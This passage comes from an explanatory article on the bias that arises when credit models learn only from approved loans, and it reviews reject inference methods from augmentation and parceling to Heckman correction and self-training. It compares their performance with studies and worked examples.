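The models were compared on a separate sample of 3,000 applicants, using the bad rate among accepted applicants at approval rates between 20% and 40%. The model trained only on approved loans kept improving as its data grew, but the model trained on all outcomes was better throughout, even though it levelled off after about 100 rounds. On average, the approvals-only model's bad rate was 0.06 higher, or six more defaults per 100 loans. At the example lender's prices, those extra defaults would cost $6 a loan, more than the $5 it earns on an average loan.

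This gap is an average over all 500 rounds, including the early ones in which the approvals-only model had very little data, so the gap at the end was probably smaller. The simulated lender also approves 15% of applicants, while the measure is based on approval rates of 20% to 40%, so it partly tests the model on people the lender never lent to. A lender that stayed at 15% might lose less. The difference in the amount of data is probably not the main cause of the gap. By round 500 the approvals-only model had about 7,500 loans to learn from, compared with 50,000 outcomes for the other model, but the other model had stopped improving at around 10,000.

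The same measure gave a bad rate of about 0.014 on the lender's own loans, but the true rate on the separate sample was about 0.21. A lender that relied on the first figure when deciding to approve more people would expect one or two defaults per 100 loans and get about 21.

The gap was wider when the lender approved a smaller share of applicants. The researchers also let staff overrule the model using a feature hidden from it, which made outcomes missing not at random. The loss was above 0.05 both with no overruling and when staff overruled every decision. So even a lender that records everything it uses to decide loses accuracy by learning only from the loans it approved.

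### When an error locks in

The two simulations differ in what approved loans reveal about rejected applicants. In the one by Kozodoi and colleagues, applicants are spread smoothly over the features, with no separate group, and the lender approves 15 people in every round. Some of them are only narrowly approved, so their outcomes improve the model's predictions for people who are narrowly rejected. In the one by Chien and colleagues, the model has a separate weight for group membership, learned from data in which every member of the group had defaulted. That weight can change only with data from new loans to the group, and the model almost never approves any.

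Theoretical work supports this. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy learner can succeed without deliberate testing if people's features are diverse enough and the payoff follows a formula with fixed weights. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar payoffs, it has some chance of getting stuck in almost every instance.

Suppose the example lender's model subtracts points for a short file and adds points for a high income, and each month 40 of the 200 short-file applicants earn enough to be approved anyway. The lender sees outcomes only for those 40 loans, which do better than predicted, so retraining reduces the penalty and the lender approves more short-file applicants. A more flexible model might learn only that short-file applicants with high incomes repay, and keep rejecting the other 160. Decision-tree models, the main kind at the banks the ECB interviewed, are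 closer to the flexible model.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which retraining only on approved loans leads a lender to keep rejecting 90% of applicants, even though everyone would repay and nobody changes in response to the model. Each applicant has one feature, equal to −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies this feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the lender approves anyone whose score is at least zero. Training on everyone would set the weight to zero, and the lender would approve all applicants. But if the weight starts above zero, the lender approves only the 10% whose feature is 1. They all repay, so retraining on their loans pushes the weight up to its maximum, where it stays. If the maximum is 5, the model gives each of the other applicants less than a 1% chance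 of repaying.

This example depends on a badly chosen formula. The model has no constant term, so it can't represent everyone repaying, and it can raise its estimate for one group only by lowering it for the other. With a constant term, it could have fitted the approved loans without lowering its estimate for the rest. Still, the example shows that the people shut out can be more than a small minority, and that a simple formula can spread errors as well as correct them.

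A model's error is likely to persist when the lender refuses every applicant of a certain kind and the model can't learn about them from other applicants. This is more likely when the early data on a group is sparse or faulty, especially if lending to the group would do only slightly better than break even. If the lender still approves some applicants of every kind, or the model correctly applies what it learns about one kind to another, the feedback loop mainly makes the model less accurate. A persistent error can also end by accident, because a looser cutoff in a good year or a loan officer with discretion might let some of the group in.

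Real lenders refuse whole categories of people. In Mansouri's LendingClub data for 2012, none of the 23,097 applications without a standardized credit score led to a loan, and neither did any of the larger number below the minimum score. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26 million American consumers are "credit invisible", meaning that they have too little credit history to get credit and can't build a history without it. Some of these refusals may have been sensible.

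### Low-score borrowers who repaid

Researchers can check a lender's refusals by looking at what happened when another lender approved similar people. *Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, studies 770,523 loans from 2014 to early 2021 from Upstart, an American online lender that uses information such as education and job history alongside credit reports. Upstart supplied the data, and Carmichael works there.

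The benchmark was a traditional credit model developed in coordination with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to check Upstart's lending. It is a logistic regression on more than 1,400 credit-report variables, plus income and loan amount. It would have refused about 70% of the borrowers with credit scores under 640 whom Upstart funded. Yet Upstart's loans to low-score borrowers earned slightly higher returns on average than its other loans. Some of the people a traditional model refuses would therefore have been profitable customers, as one would expect if mistaken refusals go uncorrected.

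The study can't show that retraining on approved loans caused those refusals, because the traditional model also used less information. On Upstart's funded loans, the traditional model's AUC was about 0.60, compared with 0.66 for Upstart's model. Adding education, employment and a few similar facts raised it to about 0.64, so these facts accounted for most of the difference. Even if a traditional lender had known whether every applicant it rejected would have repaid, it might still have refused many of these people because it didn't ask about their education.

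Upstart's approval decisions also determine which outcomes are observed. The researchers found that among its borrowers the chance of default was about the same at a credit score of 620 as at 660, and they took this as a sign that scores are a poor guide for people in this range. But Upstart would have approved a low-score applicant only if other things about the person looked good. A low score among its borrowers therefore tends to come with strengths elsewhere, and the two can cancel out even if the score is informative about applicants in general. In the researchers' data on people Upstart had turned down, those with a score of 700 were about five percentage points less likely to default on a credit card within a year than those with 620, which is consistent with this explanation.

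The AUC comparison has the same limit, since it covers only loans that Upstart made. If the traditional model would have approved some people whom Upstart refused, nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Upstart also required a score of at least 600. Di Maggio and colleagues checked the credit reports of rejected applicants with scores between 500 and 600 about a year later, and found that education, type of job and the device used to apply predicted who had fallen behind on other debts. This suggests that the extra facts are useful below the minimum score too, but it doesn't show whether those people would have repaid an Upstart loan.

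The credit reports also show how a refusal can affect a person's next application. Di Maggio and colleagues compared low-score applicants who got a loan with similar ones who didn't. Those who got a loan were 1.2% less likely to default on a credit card over the next year, and their credit scores rose slightly. Upstart refused everyone whose debt payments exceeded 50% of their income, so a second comparison looked at people just above and just below that line. It put the reduction in card defaults at about 20%. The estimates are too far apart to say how large the benefit is, but both suggest that refused applicants may look worse to the next lender than if they had received a loan.

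### When many lenders use similar models

Someone wrongly refused by one lender can often borrow from another. If they repay, the repayment appears on their credit report, and the first lender may see a stronger application next time. This can break the feedback loop only if lenders make different mistakes.

Suppose five lenders each test short-file applicants with 20 loans of their own, and each has a 13% chance of wrongly rejecting the whole group. If their results are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one lender makes this mistake, but refused applicants can then go to one of the others. The chance that all five make it is about 1 in 24,000. If all five instead buy the same model from a supplier who ran a single test of 20 loans, there is a 13% chance that the group can't borrow from any of them. If they pool their tests and the supplier learns from all 100 loans,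 that chance falls to 4%. Pooling makes a mistake less likely, but every lender then makes the same mistake, and none of them collects the outcomes that would reveal it.

The best evidence on shared models comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real applications to employers that use models from pymetrics, a company that scores candidates on how they play games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected every time. Candidates can play the games only once every 330 days, so different models with similar weights score the same results repeatedly. However, very few people in the data applied to different employers that used exactly the same model, so the study mostly concerns related models.

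*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a job market in which each firm interviews a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models came from different companies but tended to agree. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all firms used models from the same company, and much higher when they all used the same model. Some of this agreement may be correct, since some résumés are a poor fit for the job.

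These figures don't carry over directly to lending. An employer can interview only a limited number of people, while a lender can approve everyone it expects to be profitable, so lenders that agree with each other don't necessarily reject a fixed share of applicants. But lenders often use the same credit reports, and models trained on the same information are likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if different companies build them.

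Philosophers disagree about whether such exclusion is wrong in itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out Creel's argument that people shut out by every firm could reasonably reject the system if a workable, cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than the same number of different people. In the five-lender example, separate tests would meet this condition. They cost the lenders very little, because loans to short-file applicants are profitable on average, and they almost remove the chance that every lender shuts out the whole group.

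## How reject inference fills in the missing outcomes

Credit modellers have tried to learn from rejected loan applications since at least the 1980s. Any method for doing this is called reject inference. Most of these methods guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, then train the next model on those guesses (pseudo-labels) together with the real outcomes of approved loans. The methods differ in where the guesses come from and in what the lender must assume about that source.

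### Giving every reject a definite outcome

The crudest method adds every rejected applicant to the training data as a default, then trains the next model on that data. It needs only the old applications. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that the method assumes a default rate among rejects high enough to make the label roughly right. The example lender's rate is far too low. Only 20 of its 200 short-file applicants would default, but the method records 200 defaults. The new model learns that people with short files never repay, and no later loan contradicts this. *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, an article for working modellers, warns that this produces a self-fulfilling loop.

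In the hard cutoff method, the lender fits a model to its approved loans, predicts each reject's default risk, and compares the prediction with a threshold. It adds rejects above the threshold to the training data as defaults and the rest as repayers, then refits the model on everyone. The method assumes that the model ranks and scales the risk of rejects correctly, but it can record the wrong number of defaults even when that assumption holds. Suppose the model gives all 200 short-file applicants a 20% risk. With a threshold of 15%, the lender records 200 defaults. With a threshold of 50%, which amounts to choosing the likelier outcome for each person, it records none. Because all the applicants have the same predicted risk, no threshold can produce the 40 defaults that the model predicts, or the true 20.

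In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) analyse reclassification, the version that gives each rejected applicant the more likely outcome. They show that its estimates stay biased no matter how much data the lender has. Treating a probability as a certainty makes the link between features and repayment look stronger than it is, so the refitted model pushes its predictions too close to 0 and 1. They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated applicants, hiding the outcomes of everyone whose chance of repaying was below 30%. A model fitted only to the remaining cases stayed very close to the one fitted to all outcomes, while the model refitted after reclassification was visibly too steep.

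### Splitting each reject between two outcomes

Fuzzy augmentation gives each rejected applicant partial weight in both outcomes instead of a single label. The lender first fits a model to approved loans. It then adds each reject to the training data twice, once as a default and once as a repayment, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A reject with a 20% predicted risk of default counts as 0.2 of a default and 0.8 of a repayment. Finally, the lender refits the model on the enlarged data.

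Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that if the model is a logistic regression, the refit leaves its weights unchanged. The old weights already fit the approved loans best, and no others could fit the added rows better, because those rows contain the old model's own predictions. The old weights therefore also fit the combined data best. This holds however the lender chose which loans to approve and whether or not the model has the right form. The main side effect is that software counting the invented rows as evidence will report misleadingly small margins of error.

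Modellers at Crédit Agricole's consumer-lending arm had an in-house method, "twins", that also reproduces the model fitted to funded applicants alone. It fits one logistic regression to predict repayment among funded applicants and another to predict funding among all applicants, then uses the two scores as the only inputs to a third regression on the funded loans. Both scores are weighted sums of the same features, so the third regression is also a weighted sum of them, and its best fit is the first regression.

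A different procedure is also called fuzzy augmentation. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) describes a version in which a rejected applicant's weight as a default is the estimated probability of rejection, so someone with a 70% chance of rejection counts as 0.7 of a default. This does change the model, but it treats the chance of rejection as the chance of default. The example lender rejects anyone with a default risk above 15%, so an applicant at 16% would have a rejection probability near 100% and count as an almost certain default.

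### When rejected applications add information

Ehrhardt and colleagues explain the failure of fuzzy augmentation with a more general argument. Let *θ* stand for the weights in a model of repayment and *φ* for the weights in a model of the lender's decisions. If acceptance depended only on recorded features (missing at random) and the two sets of weights have no connection, the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the two models fit all the lender's records, splits into two sums:

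Σ over approved loans of log P(*Y* | *X*; *θ*) + Σ over all applicants of log P(*A* | *X*; *φ*).

Rejected applicants appear only in the second sum, which does not contain *θ*. We can learn from their applications how the lender decides, but not how features relate to repayment. A logistic regression fitted only to approved loans will approach the right weights as loans accumulate if it is correctly specified, meaning that some set of weights gives every applicant's true risk.

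The result also requires approved loans that vary in every feature. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) describes a lender that refuses all unemployed applicants and so can't estimate the effect of unemployment. The example lender has the same problem with short files. The argument of Ehrhardt and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, and it implies that using the refused applications won't solve it either.

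A method can add information only if one of the argument's premises is false or the lender uses outside knowledge. The formula might be wrong. If risk rises slowly at first and then steeply, a straight-line model fitted mostly to safe borrowers will misjudge risky ones, and the lender can use the rejects' characteristics to see where the model needs to fit well. Acceptance might also have depended on something unrecorded, in which case the method has to include some knowledge of how the decisions were made.

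New features can help too. *Cloning reject inference*, an article by the identity-fraud company SentiLink, notes that the law may restrict the features in a credit model more tightly than those in a model that labels rejects. If the labelling model uses extra features, its guesses carry information that the final model would otherwise lack, but those guesses must still be accurate.

Another approach is to make stronger assumptions about borrowers' features. A generative model describes the features of repayers and defaulters separately, for example with a bell curve for each group. The features of rejected applicants then help to locate the two curves, even though their outcomes are unknown. Ehrhardt and colleagues consider this the most promising direction for reject inference, and *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses neural networks for the same purpose.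 The gain comes from the assumed shapes of the curves, so if those are wrong, the model can perform worse than one trained only on approved loans.

The no-gain result covers logistic regression and other models that estimate P(*Y* | *X*) directly. Ehrhardt and colleagues argue that decision trees are different because the mix of applicants in the training data affects where a tree splits. A tree trained on approved loans can therefore be biased even when outcomes are missing at random. The large European banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used tree-based models, so they have a stronger case for some correction than a bank with a traditional scorecard.

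The lender can't tell from its records whether hidden factors influenced which applicants it accepted. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a result that every model in which hidden factors did influence acceptance has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the records equally well. They recommend that modellers using logistic regression train on funded loans alone unless they have real information about rejected applicants' repayment or about how the lender chose whom to accept.

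### Parceling

Parceling lets the modeller choose how much riskier to assume rejects are than approved borrowers with the same score. The lender fits a model to approved loans, scores all applicants, and sorts them into bands of similar predicted risk. In each band, it multiplies the default rate of approved borrowers by a factor the modeller chooses, usually above 1. It then randomly labels that share of the band's rejects as defaults and refits the model. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a variant that instead splits each reject into a fractional default and a fractional non-default, as fuzzy augmentation does, and applies the factor to the model's predicted default rate.

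For example, suppose 500 applicants have predicted risks between 10% and 15%. The model would approve them all, but loan officers refused 100. Of the 400 approved, 48 defaulted, a rate of 12%.

| Factor | Assumed default rate of the 100 rejects | Defaults assigned | Default rate for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.0% | 12 | 12.0% |
| 1.15 | 13.8% | 14 | 12.4% |
| 1.50 | 18.0% | 18 | 13.2% |
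| 2.50 | 30.0% | 30 | 15.6% |

According to Ehrhardt and colleagues, a factor of 1.15 for every band is a common in-house choice. The choice of factor hardly matters in this band, because it would have to exceed 2.25 to push the estimated default rate past the example lender's break-even point of 15%. In a riskier band, the factor can determine whether lending looks profitable. Suppose the lender approved only 50 of 500 applicants and 8 of them defaulted, a rate of 16%. A factor of 1.15 puts the band's estimated default rate at 18.2%, so the lender keeps refusing most applicants, while a factor of 0.9 puts it at 14.6%, which makes the band look profitable.

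A factor below 1 can make sense. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that applicants without a loan include people whom the lender approved but who never returned the contract, perhaps because they had a better offer elsewhere. Some of them may be safer than the people who took the lender's loan.

The factor is the same ratio that Rambachan and colleagues limit with Γ, but they report how conclusions vary across a range of values, while parceling uses a single value. Parceling can work when outcomes are missing not at random, but only if the modeller picks the right factor, and approved loans contain no evidence about it. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) likewise advises using reject inference with care, because in this situation it relies entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test. In bands where the lender approved nobody, there is also no observed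 rate to multiply by the factor.

### Reweighting

Reweighting, which the older credit literature calls augmentation, adds no invented outcomes. The lender weights each approved loan by the inverse of its probability of approval, as explained earlier, and chooses *θ* to maximize

Σ over approved loans of [1 / P(*A* = 1 | *X*)] × log P(*Y* | *X*; *θ*).

The lender first has to estimate the approval probabilities. A common method is to score all applicants with a model fitted to approved loans, divide the score range into ten bands of equal width, and use each band's approval rate as the probability for applicants in that band.

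If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, the weighted sum approximates the sum over all applicants, and maximizing it gives the best available fit to all of them. If the model is also correctly specified, the unweighted fit converges to the same result, so the weights are unnecessary.

Banasik and Crook illustrate the trade-off in weighting by fitting a straight line through points. If the true relationship is straight, giving marginal borrowers extra weight makes the estimated slope less precise, because it concentrates the fit on a narrow range of points. If the relationship curves, the extra weight makes the line fit better near the cutoff, where the lender most needs to rank applicants. Weighting is worthwhile when this better fit outweighs the loss of precision.

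Lending rules often leave no overlap between approved and rejected applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of jobless people, whom lenders never fund. Reweighting also has no effect on the model if the lender followed its rule exactly and the modeller knows the rule, because every approved loan then has an approval probability of 1 and all the weights are equal.

Weights based on recorded features can't correct for unrecorded ones, and they may make the estimates worse. When a lender approves someone whose recorded features made approval unlikely, the lender often does so because of a strength that the file doesn't show. Reweighting counts that borrower several times to represent applicants who lacked that strength.

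### Heckman's correction and the bivariate probit

James Heckman, an economist, published a correction in 1979 for exactly this kind of hidden selection. It uses two equations. One describes the decision and the other the outcome, which is a continuous quantity such as the amount a loan loses:

approval: *a* = *αZ* + *u*, and the lender makes the loan if *a* > 0;

outcome: *y* = *βX* + *ε*, which the lender sees only if it makes the loan.

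*Z* and *X* are the recorded features in each equation, and *α* and *β* are their weights. The error terms *u* and *ε* represent the effects of everything unrecorded. Heckman assumed they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. In lending, *ρ* will often be negative, because an unrecorded factor such as a good impression in an interview raises *u* and lowers the expected loss. If *ρ* is zero, outcomes are missing at random and no correction is needed.

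Among approved loans the average outcome is *βX* + *ρσλ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of *ε* and *λ* depends only on the chance of approval. Someone with an 84% chance of approval has a *λ* of 0.29, and someone with a 16% chance has a *λ* of 1.53. The less likely the approval, the more the hidden factors must have favoured it. The method has two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability using the normal curve, to the decisions on all applicants. Use it to compute *λ* for each approved one.
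2. Regress the outcome of approved loans on *X* and *λ* together. To predict for a new applicant, use *βX* and leave out the *λ* term.

Default is a yes-or-no event, so credit modellers more often use the bivariate probit with selection, which Meng and Schmidt proposed in 1985. It keeps the approval equation and replaces *y* with a hidden tendency to default, *d* = *βX* + *ε*, where the borrower defaults if *d* is above zero. It estimates both equations and *ρ* together.

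Suppose each applicant has a 50% chance of approval and a 50% chance of default. If the correlation *ρ* is zero, half of the approved borrowers default. If *ρ* is −0.5, a third of them default, and two-thirds of the rejected applicants would have defaulted if approved. A model fitted only to the approved loans would then estimate the whole group's default risk at 33% instead of 50%.

*ρ* is hard to find. In the earlier interview example, a loan officer approved 60 of 100 people with identical files and 3 of the 60 defaulted. The officer could have chosen at random from a group with a 5% risk or shrewdly from a group with a 13% risk. Now suppose a second officer, randomly assigned a similar 100 people, approves 90 of them and 9 default. The default rate rises from 5% to 10% as approval gets easier, which suggests that the officers can tell, at least partly, who is riskier. The normal curve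 then extends the trend to the case where everyone gets a loan.

Which loan officer handled the file affects approval but presumably not repayment. Economists call the requirement for such a variable the exclusion restriction. Without such a variable, the method can separate *λ* from the ordinary features only by the curvature of *λ*. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) points to the resulting multicollinearity, meaning that *λ* and the features carry almost the same information.

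Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared ways of handling missing outcomes in a simulation that did not involve loans. The outcome's random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the selection and outcome errors had a correlation of 0.9. In the region where the simulation hid most outcomes, plain neural networks were off by 0.44 on average, and reweighting with the exact selection probabilities raised the error to 0.68. The two-step correction reduced the error to 0.002 when the data included a variable that affected only selection, but without such a variable the error was 0.78. Howe built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumption that the errors are normally distributed, so a lender should expect less accurate results even with such a variable.

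Banasik and Crook also worked out that the bivariate probit helps a lender only if past decisions reflected some factor outside the old scoring rule, such as staff overriding the score, and that factor affects default and is missing from the new model. If the lender applied the old rule exactly, *u* is always zero and correlates with nothing, so the method offers no improvement. This holds even if the old rule used a feature that the new model omits, such as a court judgment for unpaid debt.

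Some statisticians look for a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but is unrelated to acceptance once repayment and the other features are taken into account. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict default will already have used any feature that predicts it. Weak shadow variables are little help. In one of his simulations with 2 million records, correcting for strong hidden selection left about as much information as 96,000 equally weighted records.

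### Borrowing the outcome from another lender

Some rejected applicants get a loan elsewhere, and a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records, may have a record of whether they repaid it. A lender can buy these records, find the rejected applicants who opened an account soon after their refusal, and use their repayment outcomes as the missing labels. Kozodoi and colleagues also mention labels taken from bureau scores or from an applicant's earlier loan.

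Unlike anything a model infers from approved loans, these labels contain evidence that the lender's own data lack. The lender still has to assume that the person would have repaid its loan as they repaid the other one. According to the article for modellers mentioned above, this assumption is weak because the other lender may have set a different credit limit and different terms. The example lender's short-file applicants default 10% of the time at its usual price and 16% at a higher one. If they all went to a competitor charging the higher price, the bureau would report a 16% default rate, and the example lender would conclude that it had been right to refuse them.

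The records also cover only people whom another lender approved. If 60 of the 200 short-file applicants borrow elsewhere, the other 140 still have no outcome, and the 60 may be more likely to repay than the rest. Lenders in some countries don't have these records. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that French lenders have no such bureau information on rejected applicants.

### Self-training

Self-training applies hard labels gradually. The lender fits a model to approved loans and uses it to score the rejects by default risk. It labels only the rejects with the most extreme scores, the lowest as repayers and the highest as defaulters, and adds them to the training data. It then refits the model, scores the remaining rejects, and repeats the process until none are left or a stopping rule applies.

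Self-training assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and that the model is usually right when it is confident. Rejected applicants differ from accepted ones by design, so neither assumption is safe. The model's early mistakes also become training data for later rounds.

Suppose the example lender tested 20 short-file applicants and, by bad luck, 4 defaulted, a rate of 20% instead of the true 10%. The short-file rejects now look riskiest, so the loop labels 50 of them as defaults. The training data then contain 54 defaults among 70 short-file applicants, and the refitted model estimates their risk at 77%. The next round labels another 150 as defaults, which raises the estimate to 93%, although the lender has collected no new evidence. Under a plain lock-out, the estimate would have stayed at 20%.

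Kozodoi and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that simulated 500 rounds of lending, offer a version meant to limit this damage, called bias-aware self-learning. It extends the method in their 2019 paper and has four stages:

1. **Filter the rejects.** The lender trains an isolation forest on approved applicants. This algorithm makes random splits in the data and counts how many it takes to separate a case from the rest, so unusual cases stand out quickly. The lender discards the rejects least like the accepts, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like the accepts, because they add little.
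2. **Label with a weak model.** From the remaining rejects the lender draws a random sample and scores it with a logistic regression that includes a penalty to keep the model simple. It labels the safest few per cent as repayers and a larger share of the riskiest as defaulters, since rejects presumably default more often than accepts. The score thresholds from the first round stay fixed afterwards.
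3. **Train with a strong model.** The lender fits boosted decision trees to the approved loans and the newly labelled rejects. This becomes the credit model.
4. **Stop early.** After each round the lender estimates the new model's performance on a held-out set of accepts and rejects. It stops when the estimate no longer improves, when no reject passes the thresholds, or after a set number of rounds.

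For instance, if 1,000 rejected applications remain after filtering, the lender might sample 400, label the 20 safest as repaid and the 40 riskiest as defaulted, and return the other 340 to the pool for later rounds.

The method labels the rejects with a logistic regression because boosted trees, although they rank applicants well, produce more extreme and less well calibrated scores, which would make the labels overconfident. Trees also can't extrapolate beyond the feature values in their training data, whereas a logistic regression can continue a trend into the range where the rejects lie. The method therefore assumes that the trend continues there, which the boosted trees alone would not.

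The rejected applicants in the held-out set have no repayment outcomes, so the early-stopping rule simulates them. It takes a default probability for each reject, usually from an earlier credit model's score, draws random outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averages the performance measure over the draws. If the earlier model misestimated a group's default risk, the stopping rule repeats the error.

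Kozodoi and colleagues argue that trying to remove all the bias adds noise, and that a small reduction can improve predictions more than a large one. But their safeguards do little for a group that the lender has shut out completely. The filter drops members who look very different from approved applicants, and the weak model labels the rest using the same approved loans that led to the group's exclusion.

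### Newer methods

Confident inlier extrapolation, proposed by Ribeiro and Raimundo, is also a form of self-training with an isolation forest, but in each round it fits one forest to the known repayers and another to the known defaulters. It also fits a classifier to all the labelled data each round. A reject is added to the training data as a repayer only if it resembles the known repayers and is among those the classifier rates most likely to repay, and equivalent conditions apply to defaulters. The lender sets how many rejects to add per round and what share of them should be defaults.

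Kozodoi and colleagues discard the rejects who most resemble approved applicants, while Ribeiro and Raimundo keep the ones who resemble the labelled cases. The disagreement reflects a trade-off, because guessing an outcome is safest for rejects who resemble known borrowers, but those rejects add the least new information.

Lenders' data may include little information about each rejected applicant. Ribeiro and Raimundo show that LendingClub's public data from 2007 to 2018 cover about 27.6 million rejected applications and 2.3 million loans, but have only nine features for each rejection, compared with 151 for each loan. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, a 2026 account of the same method, reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and measures designed for rejected applicants.

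Other recent work builds the lender's decision into a neural network. *RMT-Net* (2022) trains one network to predict approval and default together, on the view that the two are closely related. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces both of Heckman's equations with networks that use the text of a loan request as well as its figures. It trains both networks with a single loss, which penalizes wrong predictions of funding for every request and wrong predictions of repayment for the funded ones. Training also estimates the correlation between the errors.

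*Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation* uses data from Prosper, an American site where individuals bid to fund other people's loans. Of 231,144 requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008, lenders funded 19,484, or 8.4%, and 35.3% of those defaulted. Cong and colleagues report that the model corrected for selection bias predicts better than the alternatives across all applications. No one can check that directly, because nobody knows whether the unfunded 91.6% would have been repaid.

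In the equations Cong and colleagues give, both networks use the same loan features, and no variable affects only funding. The correction then depends on the error terms following a normal distribution, a situation where Howe found large errors. A flexible outcome network can also absorb the selection effect into its predictions. When Howe trained both parts together without precautions, the estimated correlation fell to 0.16, though the true value was 0.8. Fixing the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training passes solved this, but only when there was an exclusion variable. Howe recommends the older two-step approach as the default.

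*Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference* (Ding and Sykes, 2026) focuses on choosing which rejects to include. It formulates the choice as an optimization problem made up of yes-or-no decisions, which ordinary computers or quantum annealers (machines built for such problems) can solve. This could make selection more systematic for a lender with millions of rejected applications, but it does not by itself make the rejects' labels more accurate.

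## How reject inference performs against known outcomes

A fair test of reject inference needs repayment outcomes for people a lender would normally refuse. Few lenders have such data, so most researchers test on approved loans. Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier studies in the appendix to their 2024 paper. Only seven of these had a test sample that represented all applicants, and four of those seven used the same British data.

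### Tests on approved loans

Reject inference is meant to improve predictions about people unlike past borrowers, but a test on past borrowers leaves those people out. Such a test could miss both a large improvement in how a method ranks rejected applicants and large errors in the outcomes it fills in for them.

Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, tested several reject inference methods using 198,587 applications that a large French consumer lender received in 2013. The lender refused 72% of them based on its score. Nguyen fitted a logistic regression to the 56,016 funded loans, refitted it with each method, and tested all the versions on 35,726 loans funded in the first half of 2014. The Gini coefficient (twice the AUC minus 1) was 39% with no reject inference, 38% with reweighting, and 39% with either parceling or fuzzy augmentation.

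Nguyen nevertheless concludes that reject inference is worthwhile, mainly because it reduced overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. Parceling lowered the Gini on the training data from 46% to 38%, which closed the gap with the test result, but the model did no better on new loans. The training Gini fell because the data now included 142,571 invented outcomes, which were harder to rank.

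Another result looks like a calculation error. Fuzzy augmentation put the default rate of all applicants at 43%, compared with 5% for funded loans. Counting every reject once as a full default and once as a full repayment gives 43%, so the weights that the method depends on may have been left out. The test on funded loans did not reveal this possible error, because the Gini stayed at 39%.

Test scores can also improve while the training data get worse. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulated a lender that starts with a random sample of borrowers and then retrains its model on the people the model approves. Over the rounds, precision and recall, two common measures of classifier performance, improved while the training data grew more biased. The simulation did not include reject inference.

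### A British lender that accepted nearly everyone

Banasik and Crook had data on 12,208 people from a British lender that occasionally accepted almost every applicant, at a cost, to get a complete record. The lender also noted whom it would normally have refused. An applicant counted as bad if the lender passed the account on for debt recovery within 12 months.

Reject inference had nothing to correct under the lender's normal rule. The rule would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those accepted went bad. A model trained only on this group predicted everyone's outcomes as well as a model trained on all applicants. Banasik and Crook suggest that such a lenient rule already accepts enough bad risks for a model to learn to identify them.

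They therefore made up stricter acceptance rules. They built an acceptance score from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and divided the ranking into fifths. Repayment rates ranged from 89% in the safest fifth to 45% in the riskiest. They then trained models on the safest fifth alone, the safest two-fifths, and so on, and tested each model on 3,222 applicants from all five groups.

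| Trained on | AUC on similar accepts | AUC on all applicants | AUC on all applicants, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.736 |
| Safest two-fifths | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Safest three-fifths | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Safest four-fifths | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| Everyone | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

As the acceptance rule became stricter, the model appeared to perform better on the applicants it had accepted but performed worse on all applicants. Reweighting made the ranking worse at every level of strictness. The bivariate probit changed the AUC by no more than 0.0002 compared with an ordinary probit, because the estimated correlation between the errors in its two equations was close to zero.

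Banasik and Crook's account of the first row shows why reweighting failed. The training sample had 1,289 accepts and 5,157 rejects. Most of the accepts had a high estimated chance of acceptance and so received little extra weight. The 167 accepts who looked like people the rule would refuse had to represent the rejects, but only about 10% of them defaulted, compared with 39% of the rejects. Reweighting therefore gave heavy weight to a small group that resembled the rejects in their recorded characteristics but repaid like the accepts.

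In the same tests, a strict lender's model, trained only on the safest fifth of applicants, classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone and 66.6% for a rule that approves everybody. If the lender kept its model but set the cutoff to match the true share of all applicants who would repay, it would get 72.6% right. About two-thirds of the 3.5-point loss therefore came from misjudging how risky the applicants were overall, and the rest from ranking them badly.

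### Monedo's random sample

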